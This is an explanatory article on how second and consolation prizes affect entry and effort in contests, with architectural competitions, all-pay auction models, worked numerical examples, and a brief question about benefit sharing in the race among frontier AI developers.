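# Consolation prizes and the entry of weaker contestants

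## Contests, prizes and the decision to enter

In economics, a contest is a competition in which rivals spend effort or money to win prizes and do not get it back if they lose. Lobbying campaigns, promotion ladders and research races are examples. Megidish and Sela, in *Allocation of Prizes in Contests with Participation Constraints*, say the main feature of a contest is that everyone spends something, whether they win or not. Some potential contestants stay out because they would lose what they spent if they did not win. An organiser who wants more of them to enter can offer prizes for second or third place as well as for first. According to Sisak's (2009) survey of the field, *Multiple-Prize Contests*, whether that is a good idea depends on the organiser's goal, the contestants and the type of contest.

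### An architectural competition

In April 2024 the backers of a new museum of architecture and design in Helsinki invited architects to submit designs. The Foundation for the Finnish Museum of Architecture and Design (2025) reported 624 proposals in *JKMM Architects wins global competition to design Finland's new Museum of Architecture*. A jury chose five for a second round, and the other 619 entrants received no prize money. The jury ranked the five finalists in September 2025. JKMM, a Helsinki practice, came first and won €60,000 and the job of designing the building, which has a construction budget of up to €70 million. The other four finalists received €35,000, €25,000, €20,000 and €10,000. Each of the five also received €50,000 to develop its proposal, as the foundation had announced in *Five Designs Shortlisted for Finland's New Museum of Architecture and Design*.

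The cash was split fairly evenly among the finalists, with the winner receiving €110,000 of the €400,000, a little over a quarter. Malcolm Reading's *Design by Moreau Kusunoki Architectes wins Guggenheim Helsinki competition* (2015) reported that an earlier competition for a Guggenheim museum on the same harbour drew 1,715 entries and paid €100,000 to the winner and €55,000 to each of the five other finalists. The winner's share was again just over a quarter. But architects compete mainly for the commission, which goes to only one firm, so the full rewards are much less equal than the cash prizes.

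Professional bodies call for lower prizes. The International Union of Architects' *UIA Competition Guide* (2017) requires at least three and recommends up to ten, and the Union wants the prize money to attract competitors from all countries. The Royal Architectural Institute of Canada, in *Competition Awards and Payments* (2025), advises three to five prizes in an open competition, with the lower ones together worth about twice the first. It says payment helps ensure that "the best architects will compete". So the concern is to attract strong firms, which have other work to turn to, as well as weak ones.

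For *The Cost of Competing*, Bernstein (2012) interviewed several small practices about the cost of entering competitions. Markus Dochantschi of the New York firm studioMDA estimated that a model costs $5,000 to $15,000 and high-resolution renderings another $5,000 to $10,000. His firm spent about $25,000 on an entry for a Winter Olympics building in Munich, competed against 50 firms, and lost. Bercy Chen Studio in Texas paid about $16,000 out of pocket for one losing entry and estimated the cost in time and sidelined work at about $50,000.

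### Effort, prizes and strength

Effort is whatever a contestant puts in to improve its rank, such as hours at the drawing board or money for a better model. Economists usually measure effort on one scale for all contestants and let the cost per unit differ between them. A weaker contestant is then one for whom a given level of performance costs more. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The optimal allocation of prizes in contests*, model ability this way. Lower costs need not come from talent. Siegel (2008), in *All-Pay Contests*, uses the example of lobbying firms, where one firm may have lower costs because it borrows more cheaply or has its offices closer to the official it wants to influence.

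The prize structure is how a given sum of prize money is divided among first place, second place and so on. In *Competition amongst Contests*, Azmat and Möller write it as a list of shares that add up to one and never increase from one rank to the next. A winner-take-all structure gives everything to first place, so its list is (1, 0, 0, …). One of their examples is NASA's 2007 competition for a better astronaut glove, which had a single prize of $250,000. The Canadian rule gives about a third to the winner, so if there were only three prizes, all three would be roughly equal.

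A consolation prize is any payment for finishing below first place that only contestants can receive, such as the €35,000 for second place in the Helsinki competition. A grant to every architect in Finland would not count, because a firm could collect it without entering.

Contests also differ in how effort determines rank. In an all-pay auction, the contestant who puts in the most effort always wins, and nobody gets their effort back. In a lottery contest, more effort raises the chance of winning but does not guarantee it. In the simplest version, each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort, so someone who puts in 30 units against a rival's 10 wins three times out of four. An architectural jury presumably falls between the two.

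### Equilibrium and mixed strategies

Each contestant's best level of effort depends on how much effort the others make. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each contestant, such that no contestant could do better by changing only its own. Economists use this idealisation to predict how contestants will behave once they have all worked out what to expect, but real contestants may misjudge the odds.

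In an all-pay auction, an equilibrium often cannot consist of fixed efforts. Suppose two equally strong contestants compete for a single prize of €100,000, and each unit of effort costs €1. If the first were sure to put in 40,000 units, the second would put in slightly more and win. The first would then want to go higher still or put in nothing. The bidding could climb until winning cost as much as the prize was worth. At that point one contestant would do as well to drop out, and the other, now unopposed, would want to cut its effort to almost nothing, which would tempt its rival back in.

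The solution is a mixed strategy, which means choosing effort at random with set probabilities. Suppose that each contestant picks a number between 0 and 100,000, with every number equally likely. Against such a rival, an effort of 30,000 units has a 30% chance of winning. Expected winnings are then €30,000, exactly what the effort costs. The same holds for any other number in the range, so neither contestant can gain by switching to a particular level.

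Randomising isn't limited to equal rivals. In Siegel's example, three firms lobby for a monopoly worth 1, and the strongest could lobby so hard that neither rival would find it worthwhile to match it. If this cost the strongest firm 0.6, its profit would be 0.4. But if it were certain to lobby that hard, its rivals would scale back, and it could then save money by easing off. A rival could then overtake it, so the strongest firm has to randomise as well. People don't literally set budgets at random, but a looser reading is that rivals cannot predict each other's effort exactly, and that each has reason to keep it that way.

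When efforts are random, a contestant takes part, or is "active", if it makes a positive effort with positive probability in equilibrium. A firm that registers but never sends in a drawing is not active. One of the first steps in analyzing a model of a contest is to determine how many contestants are active.

### The decision to enter

A would-be contestant compares what it can expect from the contest with what it would get elsewhere. It enters if its expected winnings, minus the cost of its effort, minus the entry cost, are at least as large as its outside payoff. In symbols:

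p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + p₃V₃ + … − c·e − F ≥ u

V₁ is the first prize, V₂ the second, and so on. The probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the contestant's chances of finishing in each place. Its effort is e, and c is the cost of each unit of effort, so a stronger contestant has a smaller c. F is the entry cost, which the contestant must spend to take part, before any effort that affects its rank. The outside payoff u is what it receives if it does not enter. The marginal entrant is a contestant for whom the two sides are equal, so on average it gains nothing by entering instead of staying out.

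A hypothetical example shows how a second prize can affect the decision to enter. A small firm thinks it has a 5% chance of coming first and a 25% chance of coming second in a competition with €100,000 in prize money. Its effort would cost €6,000 and the compulsory model €2,000, and it could earn a profit of €1,000 from other work over the same weeks. If the winner receives all the prize money, the firm's expected winnings are €5,000. It would lose €3,000 on average by competing, so it stays out. If the organiser pays €70,000 for first place and €30,000 for second, expected winnings rise to €3,500 plus €7,500, or €11,000. That leaves €3,000 after costs, more than the other work would earn, so the firm enters. With prizes of €80,000 and €20,000, it would expect to make €1,000 either way, which would make it the marginal entrant.

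A large firm with a 60% chance of first place and a 25% chance of second would see its expected winnings fall from €60,000 to €49,500 under the €70,000 and €30,000 split. It would probably still enter, but it might not try as hard. The calculation doesn't capture this because it held every firm's chances fixed. If the large firm eases off, the small firm's chances improve. If three more small firms make the same calculation and enter, each one's chance of second place shrinks. The probabilities in the condition depend on who enters and how hard they try in equilibrium, so nobody can work out the effect of a second prize from the prize amounts alone.

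Real entry decisions follow the condition only roughly. If all 50 firms in Dochantschi's Munich competition had the same chance, a $25,000 entry would have paid off only if winning was worth at least $1.25 million. With 18 competitors, as in the German competition that studioMDA won, the figure drops to $450,000. Dochantschi does prefer competitions that limit the number of entries. But the firm can afford to enter only when it has money coming in, so it may have to skip a competition worth entering. Dochantschi also often values the time of the firm's principal at zero. Bernstein notes that being short-listed can be great publicity, which works like a consolation prize that the organiser doesn't pay for.

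The outside payoff is easy to count twice. When Bercy Chen Studio valued its time and sidelined work at $50,000, part of that figure was income the firm could have earned elsewhere. That income belongs either among the costs on the left of the condition or in u on the right, but not in both.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

People who say that a prize structure "encourages competition" may mean any of four things: more contestants take part, contestants try harder on average, total effort rises, or the best single effort is higher. These can move in different directions. Suppose a competition with only a first prize attracts two strong firms, and adding a second prize brings in two weaker ones. The numbers are again invented, and the last two rows are alternative outcomes.

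| Prizes | Effort of each firm | Number taking part | Effort per contestant | Total effort | Best single effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prize only | 100, 80 | 2 | 90 | 180 | 100 |
| Second prize added, feeble newcomers | 70, 50, 20, 10 | 4 | 37.5 | 150 | 70 |
| Second prize added, keener newcomers | 70, 50, 40, 30 | 4 | 47.5 | 190 | 70 |

In the second row, participation doubles and the other three measures fall. In the third, total effort rises slightly, although the best entry is worse by the same amount as in the second row. Effort per contestant is the most misleading of the four measures because it can fall even when nobody reduces their effort. If the strong firms had stayed at 100 and 80 and the newcomers had added 20 and 10, the average would still have fallen from 90 to 52.5.

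Which quantity matters depends on the organiser's aim. A client who will build one museum cares mostly about the best design. Azmat and Möller, who analyse participation and total effort as separate aims, point out that the organisers of a big-city marathon want elite runners because they bring media interest. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (2022) likewise has separate calculations for expected total effort and expected highest effort when an organiser limits the number of contestants. An organiser who wants high participation may also count only some participants. In one part of their model in *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests*, Deng and Li (2025) assume an organiser who wants as many participants as possible above a certain skill level and gives no credit for the rest.

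### The question about advanced AI

Frontier developers, the companies and state projects that try to build the most capable AI systems of their time, are also in a contest, but no organiser sets the prizes. They spend heavily before anyone knows who will win. Benefit sharing is a commitment to pass part of the gains from advanced AI to parties other than the developer that earned them. Some proposals are mainly about distribution, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the American public to own half of the AI companies, which Hale (2026) reported in *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*. Others are partly about the race. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) suggest that sharing could make countries and companies less likely to rush, because losing would leave them less badly off. They also warn that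 some kinds of sharing could backfire. If the leader hands over technology that narrows its lead, a laggard may join a race it would otherwise have avoided, because its chance of winning has risen. A larger payoff for coming second could have a similar effect, at least if a developer has to compete to collect it. Would promises to share the gains bring in developers that would otherwise stay out, and how much more dangerous would one more developer make the race?

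## When everyone knows who is stronger: each added prize admits one more contestant

The effect of a second prize is easiest to work out in an all-pay auction where all the contestants know how strong the others are. Suppose four architecture firms, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, listed from strongest to weakest, compete for a single prize of €100. A unit of effort costs Alder €1, Birch €1.25, Cedar €2 and Dogwood €4. Even if Alder were certain to win, it would lose money by putting in more than 100 units. The limit is 80 units for Birch, 50 for Cedar and 25 for Dogwood.

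For convenience, we can say that the prize is "worth" 100, 80, 50 and 25 units to the four firms. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, point out that a weak contestant behaves the same way whether effort costs it more or it values the prize less. Entry is free for now, and a firm that stays out gets nothing.

### One prize, two active firms

Like two equally strong contestants, the firms cannot settle on fixed efforts, so they have to randomise. In equilibrium, Birch never puts in more than 80 units, because it would lose money even if it won. Alder can therefore guarantee itself a profit of about 20 by putting in slightly more than 80, so its expected profit can't be lower than that. Birch's expected profit is zero, because one of the two firms must sometimes make efforts so low that it is almost sure to lose, and Alder would be giving up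 its guaranteed profit if it did so.

These two profits determine how the firms randomise their effort. Each firm must randomise so that its rival expects the same profit from any effort between 0 and 80. G(x) is the chance that a firm puts in x units or fewer.

- For Birch to break even at every x, 80 × G(x) − x = 0 for Alder, so Alder's G(x) is x/80.
- For Alder to make 20 at every x, 100 × G(x) − x = 20 for Birch, so Birch's G(x) is (20 + x)/100.

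Alder's effort is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 80, and it averages 40. Birch puts in nothing a fifth of the time and otherwise chooses its effort the same way as Alder, so it averages 32. Total effort averages 72, and Alder wins 60% of the time.

Cedar would not gain by joining in, and Dogwood would do even worse. With 40 units of effort, Cedar would beat Alder half the time and Birch 60% of the time, so it would beat both 30% of the time. The prize is worth 50 to Cedar, so its expected return would be 15, less than the 40 units it put in. No other level of effort would be profitable either. If Cedar puts in x units, it beats Alder with probability x/80, and it can't win more often than that. Its expected return is therefore at most 50x/80, or 0.625 for each unit of effort. Cedar would have to be as strong as Birch to break even against these two.

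Baye and colleagues state the general result and credit it to Hillman and Riley. If the first, second and third contestants all value the prize differently, there is only one equilibrium, and in it everyone from the third down puts in nothing.

The result depends on there being no tie for second. If the prize were worth 80 to Cedar as well, there would be infinitely many equilibria, some with two active firms and some with three. Earlier papers had wrongly concluded that only two contestants would compete. Total effort would also depend on which equilibrium the firms played. By Baye and colleagues' formula, it would be 72 if Cedar stayed out and about 70.4 if Birch and Cedar behaved identically. Their example is a consumer group lobbying against several identical producers, each of which wants the monopoly right to run a public utility. A regulator who keeps the lobbying money does best when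 only one producer lobbies. So even when a third contestant is strong enough to compete, it may add nothing to total effort.

### Reach, threshold and power

Siegel extended the analysis to any number of equal prizes and to costs that need not rise linearly with performance. A contestant's reach is the highest performance that would not leave it worse off if it were certain to win a prize. If there are m prizes and the contestants are ranked from highest to lowest reach, the contestant in position m + 1 is the marginal one, and its reach is the threshold. A contestant's power is its net gain from winning a prize with a performance exactly at the threshold.

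His main theorem is that each contestant's expected payoff equals its power, or zero if its power is negative. With one prize of €100, Birch is marginal and the threshold is 80. Alder's power is 20, Birch's is 0, and the other two have negative power. If the organiser offers two prizes of €50 instead, each prize is worth 50 to Alder, 40 to Birch, 25 to Cedar and 12.5 to Dogwood. Cedar becomes marginal and the threshold drops to 25. Alder's expected payoff is now 25 and Birch's is 15, while Cedar's and Dogwood's are zero.

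The proof resembles the argument for one prize. Only Alder and Birch ever go above 25 units, so either can secure one of the two prizes by going just above 25. That guarantees Alder a profit of at least 25 and Birch at least 15. Among any three firms, at least one must be willing to make efforts so low that it is almost sure to finish behind the other two and win nothing, so it can't expect a profit. Two of the four firms must therefore be like this, and they can only be Cedar and Dogwood. Alder and Birch can't make more than their guaranteed amounts either, because both sometimes go right up to 25. If one of them never did, Cedar could win a prize with less than 25 units and make a profit.

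The theorem has two technical conditions. Only the marginal contestant may have a power of zero, which rules out ties like the one between Birch and Cedar. The marginal contestant's profit from winning must also keep falling all the way to the threshold.

A second theorem shows that at most m + 1 contestants are active if their costs are strictly ordered, meaning that each contestant below the marginal one is at a disadvantage to it at every level of performance. Suppose Dogwood sometimes competed for one of the two €50 prizes. Cedar could make slightly more effort than Dogwood ever does and win at least as often as Dogwood does at its highest effort, and a prize is worth more to Cedar. If Dogwood broke even, Cedar would profit, which the first theorem rules out, so Dogwood stays out.

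In an all-pay auction with m equal prizes, where each contestant values a prize differently, exactly m + 1 contestants are active. Suppose there are two prizes. If only Alder and Birch competed, each would be sure of a prize and have no reason to try, so Cedar could win one with very little effort. Cedar must therefore be active too, even though it expects to gain nothing.

The second prize brings in Cedar, the marginal entrant, but Birch gains the most from it. Birch's expected profit rises from zero to 15 units, which is €18.75 at its cost of effort, while Alder's rises from €20 to €25. Cedar's expected profit is zero, so even a small fixed cost of competing would give it a reason to stay out.

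The case of several prizes goes back to Clark and Riis (1998), in *Competition over More Than One Prize*. They had in mind employers such as Norwegian universities, which pay lecturers in the same job much the same wage and so might reward effort with paid leave, a family holiday or a promotion. They found an equilibrium and claimed it was the only one. The equilibrium was correct, but Siegel (2008), in *Constructing Equilibria in All-Pay Contests with Applications to Competitions with Conditional Investments*, found a mistake in their proof that it was unique and supplied a correct proof.

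### Splitting the prize among unequal firms

Siegel's formulas give the firms' efforts as well as their profits. With two prizes of €50, Alder always puts in at least 5 units. Below that level only Birch and Cedar compete, so Cedar must beat Birch to win a prize. Cedar breaks even if Birch's G(x) is x/25. Birch earns its profit of 15 if Cedar's G(x) is (15 + x)/40, so Cedar puts in nothing 37.5% of the time. Between 5 and 25 units all three firms compete, and the chance that a firm puts in more than x is V × √((25 − x)/50,000), where V is what a €50 prize is worth to it. Average effort is 18.3 units for Alder, 15.2 for Birch and 9.5 for Cedar.

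The same method works for three prizes of €33.33, which bring in Dogwood as well.

| Prizes | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of €100 | 40 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Two of €50 | 18.3 | 15.2 | 9.5 | 0 | 43.0 |
| Three of €33.33 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 21.6 |

Each added prize admits one more firm, and total effort falls steeply. With two prizes, Cedar contributes 9.5 units, while Alder and Birch together cut back by 38.5. Effort falls because the threshold drops from 80 to 25. Halving the prize alone would have lowered the threshold to 40, and it falls further because Alder and Birch now only have to stay ahead of Cedar. The best single effort also drops, from 50.7 units on average to 21.9, so a client who wanted one good museum would be much worse off.

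Some of this is due to dividing a fixed sum. Suppose the organiser adds money and offers two prizes of €100 each. Every effort in the second row of the table doubles, so total effort is 86, compared with 72 for one prize. Doubling the budget raises total effort by about a fifth. Alder still averages less effort than it did for a single prize, 36.7 units instead of 40.

### When a split raises total effort

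In another case, Dogwood has left and Alder is far stronger than the others. A prize of €100 is still worth 100 units to Alder, but only 10 to Birch and 9 to Cedar. With one prize, Alder puts in 5 units on average. Birch puts in nothing 90% of the time and averages 0.5, so the total averages 5.5.

With two prizes of €50, Alder averages 4.35 units, Birch 2.26 and Cedar 2.03. The total is about 8.6, more than 50% higher than with one prize. Alder takes one of the prizes 99.7% of the time, so Birch and Cedar are in effect competing for the other. They are well matched, with Birch winning a prize 55% of the time and Cedar 45%. Birch now has a good reason to try, whereas it had little when it had to beat Alder. Alder puts in almost as much as before, and never less than 4.05, because both rivals now often come close to the threshold of 4.5.

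The best single effort still falls, from about 5.2 units to 4.4. Splitting the prize therefore helps an organiser who wants more total effort but hurts one who wants the best entry, even though this case favours splitting.

Whether a split raises the total depends mainly on how close the newcomer is to the firm just above it and how far ahead the strongest firm is. If Alder stays at 100 and Birch is at 10, the formulas give a higher total with two prizes whenever Cedar's value is above about 6.2. With Birch at 80, as in the first example, Cedar's value would have to be above about 75. It was 50, far too low for the split to raise the total.

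An organiser who knows that Alder is so dominant could also ban it. Birch and Cedar would then compete for the full €100 and put in 8.55 units between them, more than the total of 5.5 with Alder present. Economists call this the exclusion principle. Here, two equal prizes produce slightly more effort than the ban, without excluding anyone. *Semi-Targeted All-Pay Auctions* examines a compromise for one strong contestant and two weak ones, in which the organiser reserves part of the prize money for the weak. Almost any reserved prize produces more total effort than a single open prize, and a well-chosen one also produces more than a ban. In the first example, banning Alder would reduce total effort from 72 units to about 41.

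If all the firms were equally strong, splitting the prize money would not change total effort. Each firm would expect zero profit, so their total spending would equal the prize money however many equal prizes it was divided into, as long as there were fewer prizes than firms. Consistent with this, *Optimal grading contests* (2022) reports from earlier work that dividing the money equally among all places but the last is optimal when abilities are known. If costs rise linearly with effort, a single prize is also optimal.

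Cohen and Sela (2008), in *Allocation of prizes in asymmetric all-pay auctions*, showed that several prizes can produce more total effort than one when contestants differ and know each other's values. The result depends on that knowledge. If ability is private, a single prize is strictly best in the model of *The effect of competition in contests* (2024), which again assumes linear costs.

### A third contestant for a single prize

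The limit of m + 1 contestants can fail if costs are not ordered. In Siegel's example, three firms lobby for a monopoly worth 1. The third firm has a reputation or an earlier investment that makes a little influence very cheap, cheaper than it is for the other two. A lot of influence costs it more than it costs them, so it is the weakest of the three by reach.

Suppose that influence of 1 would cost the strongest firm 0.6 and the second firm 1, and that smaller amounts cost proportionally less. If the third firm stayed out, the other two would randomise much as Alder and Birch do. Influence of 0.1 would then beat the second firm 46% of the time and the strongest 10% of the time, and therefore both 4.6% of the time. If the third firm could buy that much influence for less than 0.046, it would profit by joining in. It therefore can't stay out in equilibrium, and three contestants are active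 for one prize.

The argument for why Dogwood stays out doesn't apply here, because the second firm can't copy the third firm's modest effort at a lower cost. But the third firm still expects to make nothing. Its entry leaves total spending on lobbying at 0.6, because the other two together cut their spending by the amount it spends. With a large enough head start, the third firm could win for certain without anyone spending anything.

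Riyanto, Yang and Zhu (2025), in *All-pay contests with unordered cost asymmetry*, tested contests of this kind in the laboratory. Bids and payoffs mostly followed the theory, but the weakest contestants took part more often than it predicted. The researchers attributed this to those contestants' cost advantage at low bids.

### Unequal prizes

Second prizes are usually smaller than first prizes, and a small one may not attract another contestant. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* (Cohen, Lagziel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two equally strong contestants and one weak one. The first and second prizes are worth 10 and 5 to each strong contestant, and 4 and 2 to the weak one. The weak contestant stays out, although under the rule for equal prizes, two prizes would be enough for all three to compete.

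If only the two strong contestants compete, each is sure of at least the second prize. They therefore compete only over the difference between the prizes, which is 5, and each chooses its effort at random, with every level between 0 and 5 equally likely. If the weak contestant put in x units against them, its expected winnings would be 0.8x, so it would lose a fifth of a unit for every unit it put in.

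The second prize still reduces effort. If the whole 15 went to first place, the two strong contestants would put in 15 units of effort between them. With prizes of 10 and 5 they put in only 5, because each is guaranteed at least 5 before it starts. The organiser therefore loses two-thirds of the effort without attracting the weak contestant. With two equal prizes of 7.5, the weak contestant does compete, and total effort is 4.8. Moving from prizes of 10 and 5 to equal prizes therefore brings in the weak contestant and reduces effort by only 0.2.

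Cohen and colleagues show that the weak contestant stays out as long as the difference between the two prizes, as the strong contestants value them, is at least as large as the first prize and at least as large as twice the second prize, as the weak contestant values them. In this example, any prize is worth 40% as much to the weak contestant as to the strong ones, so the second prize must be more than about 5.4 of the 15, or 36% of the money, before the weak contestant competes.

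How much each contestant values the second prize also matters. In their paper's example, junior employees compete for two management posts, a better-paid one in New York and another in Tel Aviv. An Israeli candidate may value the Tel Aviv post more than its salary suggests, and more than the American candidates do. If two strong contestants care little for the second prize and a weaker one cares a lot, the weaker one may be the only contestant with a positive expected payoff.

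Results for longer lists of unequal prizes require the prizes to follow a regular pattern. Xiao (2016), in *Asymmetric all-pay contests with heterogeneous prizes*, covers prizes that shrink by a constant ratio, such as 100, 50 and 25, and prizes whose gaps change by a constant amount, such as 100, 60, 30 and 10. In both cases there is a single equilibrium, and he gives a procedure for constructing it. Xiao (2018), in *Equilibrium analysis of the all-pay contest with two nonidentical prizes*, gives explicit formulas for efforts and payoffs when there are two unequal prizes and three or more contestants with different costs. He had to use numerical methods to find the split that produces the most total effort.

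## When ability is private: a second prize moves effort from the strong to the weak

Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood knew one another's costs exactly. Competitors usually know much more about their own abilities than about their rivals', and this changes who makes an effort. In *The optimal allocation of prizes in contests*, Moldovanu and Sela assume that each contestant knows its own ability but only the distribution of its rivals' abilities. The contest is still an all-pay auction with free entry, and the organiser wants to maximise expected total effort from a fixed sum of prize money.

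In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how to divide £100 between a first and a second prize. He suggested three to one but didn't say what the organiser was trying to achieve. Moldovanu and Sela found that the best split depends on how the cost of effort rises. If each extra unit of effort costs the same as the one before (linear costs) or less (concave costs), the organiser should put all the money into a first prize. If each extra unit costs more (convex costs), two or more prizes may do better.

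### Effort with one prize and with two

Suppose three firms compete for prize money of 1. Each firm's ability, *a*, is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A firm's payoff is *a* times the prize it wins, minus its effort. Moldovanu and Sela instead divide the cost of effort by ability, but Zhang (2020) points out in *Optimal Contests with Incomplete Information and Convex Effort Costs* that the two versions are mathematically equivalent.

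In equilibrium stronger firms put in more effort, so each firm outranks only its weaker rivals. It beats a given rival with probability a and both with probability a². No firm has to randomise, because its rivals can't work out its effort without knowing its ability.

To find the effort, consider a firm that is tempted to imitate a slightly stronger one. Write Q(a) for the prize money that a firm of ability a expects to win, and b(a) for its effort. Imitation would raise the firm's winnings at the rate a·Q′(a) and its effort at the rate b′(a). If winnings rose faster, the firm would imitate a stronger one, and if effort rose faster, it would imitate a weaker one. In equilibrium the two rates must therefore be equal. A firm with an ability of 0 puts in nothing, so adding up from there gives

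b(a) = ∫₀ᵃ t·Q′(t) dt

- With one prize of 1, Q(a) = a² and Q′(a) = 2a, so effort is 2a³/3.
- With two prizes of 1/2, a firm wins a prize unless both rivals are stronger. Q(a) is then a − a²/2 and Q′(a) is 1 − a, so effort is a²/2 − a³/3.

No firm gains by deviating. For example, with one prize, a firm of ability 0.6 puts in effort of 0.144, wins 36% of the time and makes an average profit of 0.072. If it copied a firm of ability 0.8, it would win 64% of the time, but its effort would rise to 0.341 and its average profit would fall to 0.043. If it copied a firm of ability 0.4, its average profit would be 0.053.

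| Ability | Chance of a prize, one prize | Effort, one prize | Chance of a prize, two prizes | Effort, two prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.001 | 19% | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.018 | 51% | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.083 | 75% | 0.083 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.229 | 91% | 0.131 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.486 | 99% | 0.162 |

Firms with ability below 0.5 work harder when there are two prizes, and firms above 0.5 work less. Average effort rises only from 0.021 to 0.031 among the weaker firms but falls from 0.313 to 0.135 among the stronger ones. On average, total effort for the three firms drops from 1/2 to 1/4, and the best single effort drops from 0.33 to 0.13.

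Nobody drops out under either structure. Cedar stayed out of a contest for one prize because it knew it faced two stronger firms. Here, a firm of ability 0.1 has almost no chance, but both of its rivals might be even weaker, so a tiny effort is worth making. Discouraged firms still enter but make little effort, at least when entry is free. "Discouragement" is also used more broadly for the claim that differences in ability reduce effort overall. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, find no robust theoretical basis for that claim in single-stage contests.

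Strong firms gain from the split even though they win less money, because they save more in effort than they give up in winnings. A firm of ability 0.9 expects to make 0.243 with one prize and 0.284 with two. Every firm with an ability between 0 and 1 is better off, and only the organiser loses.

### What each prize contributes

A firm's effort is the sum of separate contributions from each prize. In the example, a first prize of 1 adds 2a³/3 to a firm's effort, and a second prize of 1 adds a² − 4a³/3. The second prize therefore raises the effort of firms with ability below 0.75 and lowers the effort of firms above that level, for whom it mainly reduces the loss from missing first place.

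Averaged over all abilities, the second prize has zero effect on effort. If the organiser kept the first prize at 1 and added a second prize of 1/2 from new money, total effort would stay at 1/2, and effort would only move from firms with ability above 0.75 to firms below. If the organiser took the money out of the first prize instead, each unit moved would reduce total effort by half a unit, so Galton's three-to-one split would produce total effort of 0.375.

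Moldovanu and Sela proved that, with linear costs, a first prize adds more effort on average than a second prize of the same size, whatever the distribution of ability. They had expected the answer to depend on the distribution, for instance on how many contestants had middling ability. Glazer and Hassin had shown in 1988 that a single prize is best in a case like the example above, where ability is uniformly distributed and the weakest contestant's cost of effort is infinite.

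The distribution of ability does affect how much effort the organiser loses by offering a second prize. In one of Moldovanu and Sela's examples, three contestants have costs per unit of effort anywhere between 0.5 and 1, so the strongest possible contestant is only twice as efficient as the weakest. By their formulas, total effort falls by 15%, from about 1.36 with one prize to 1.16 with two equal prizes. It falls by 50% when ability runs from 0 to 1.

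### When each unit of effort costs more than the last

Convex costs are common; a tenth hour at the drawing board, for example, is usually harder than the first. Moldovanu and Sela mention a contest at the end of a game theory course in which the economist Avinash Dixit offered $20 to the student who clapped the longest. They report that the pain of clapping is a highly convex function of its duration, and recommend several prizes.

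With convex costs, the formulas above still give what each firm spends, measured in prize money. If an effort of e costs e², effort is the square root of spending. When the organiser splits the prize, a firm of ability 0.3 then raises its effort from 0.134 to 0.190, and a firm of ability 0.9 cuts its from 0.697 to 0.402. The weak firm's extra spending buys a lot of effort because extra effort costs little when effort is low. The strong firm saves a lot of money by giving up its most expensive units of effort.

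Even so, total effort falls from 0.98 to 0.78. Squared costs have only cut the loss from a half to a fifth. In Moldovanu and Sela's example, where abilities are closer together, squared costs turn the loss into a small gain. They found that the best split is about 0.63 for first place and 0.37 for second. By their formulas, total effort is about 1.72 with one prize, 1.79 with the best split and 1.78 with two equal prizes.

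Zhang found the exact condition under which a single prize beats every other prize structure when costs are convex. When ability is uniformly distributed and costs are quadratic, a wider spread of ability favours a single prize. A second prize takes money away from the strongest contestants, which hurts the organiser more when those contestants are far ahead of the rest.

The best number of prizes also depends on the number of contestants. With ability uniform between 0 and 1 and squared costs, Zhang shows that one prize is best for up to four contestants. With five, the best prizes are 4/5 and 1/5, and with six they are 2/3, 4/15 and 1/15. As more contestants join, competition for a single prize pushes the strong to levels of effort where doing more is very costly, and the organiser does better to shift some of the effort to weaker contestants. If costs rise less steeply, in proportion to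 effort to the power 1.25, one prize remains best for up to eight contestants. The second prize adds little when it first becomes worthwhile. With five contestants and squared costs, it raises total effort by about 1%.

Minor (2010), in *Increasing Effort through Softening Incentives in Contests*, calculated much larger second prizes for abilities that are closer together. He used the same range of costs as Moldovanu and Sela but allowed the second prize to exceed the first. With squared costs, the best share for second place was 38% with three contestants, 64% with five and 84% with ten. With five contestants, moving money to second place makes roughly the most able fifth work less and everyone else work more.

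If the second prize is larger than the first, the strongest contestants would rather hold back and come second. Minor solves this with a ceiling on effort. Contestants who reach the ceiling are tied, and a lottery among them decides who gets which prize. If only one contestant reaches it, that contestant takes first prize and the one with the next highest effort takes second. Few organisers would run a competition like this, but Minor's figures suggest that even two equal prizes can make a contest too competitive when there are many contestants of similar ability.

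### Identical contestants

*Turning Up the Heat* (Fang, Noe and Strack, 2020) gives a stronger result in favour of equal prizes, assuming that all contestants are equally able and know it. With convex costs, any change that makes prizes more unequal reduces effort, and the best structure is equal prizes for every place but the last. With linear costs, that structure produces only as much effort as a single prize.

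The combined effort costs of equally strong contestants equal the total prize money, however the organiser divides it. More unequal prizes make their efforts more variable, because a contestant gains less from a middling rank and more from a high one. If costs are convex, this variability raises the cost of a given average effort, so the same total cost produces less effort, whereas if costs are concave, it produces more.

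The two cases can be compared directly for three contestants and prize money of 1. In the private case, ability is again uniform between 0 and 1.

| Cost of effort e | Identical, one prize | Identical, two equal prizes | Private ability, one prize | Private ability, two equal prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √e (concave) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| e (linear) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| e² (convex) | 1.50 | 1.67 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

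The linear row shows what the contestants spend. When contestants are identical, they spend the same total with one prize or equal prizes, so even slightly convex costs make equal prizes better. When ability is private, splitting the prize halves spending. Contestants keep part of the value of their winnings because their rivals can't tell how strong they are, and a second prize lets them keep more. With three contestants and squared costs, the savings from spreading effort more evenly don't make up for this lower spending.

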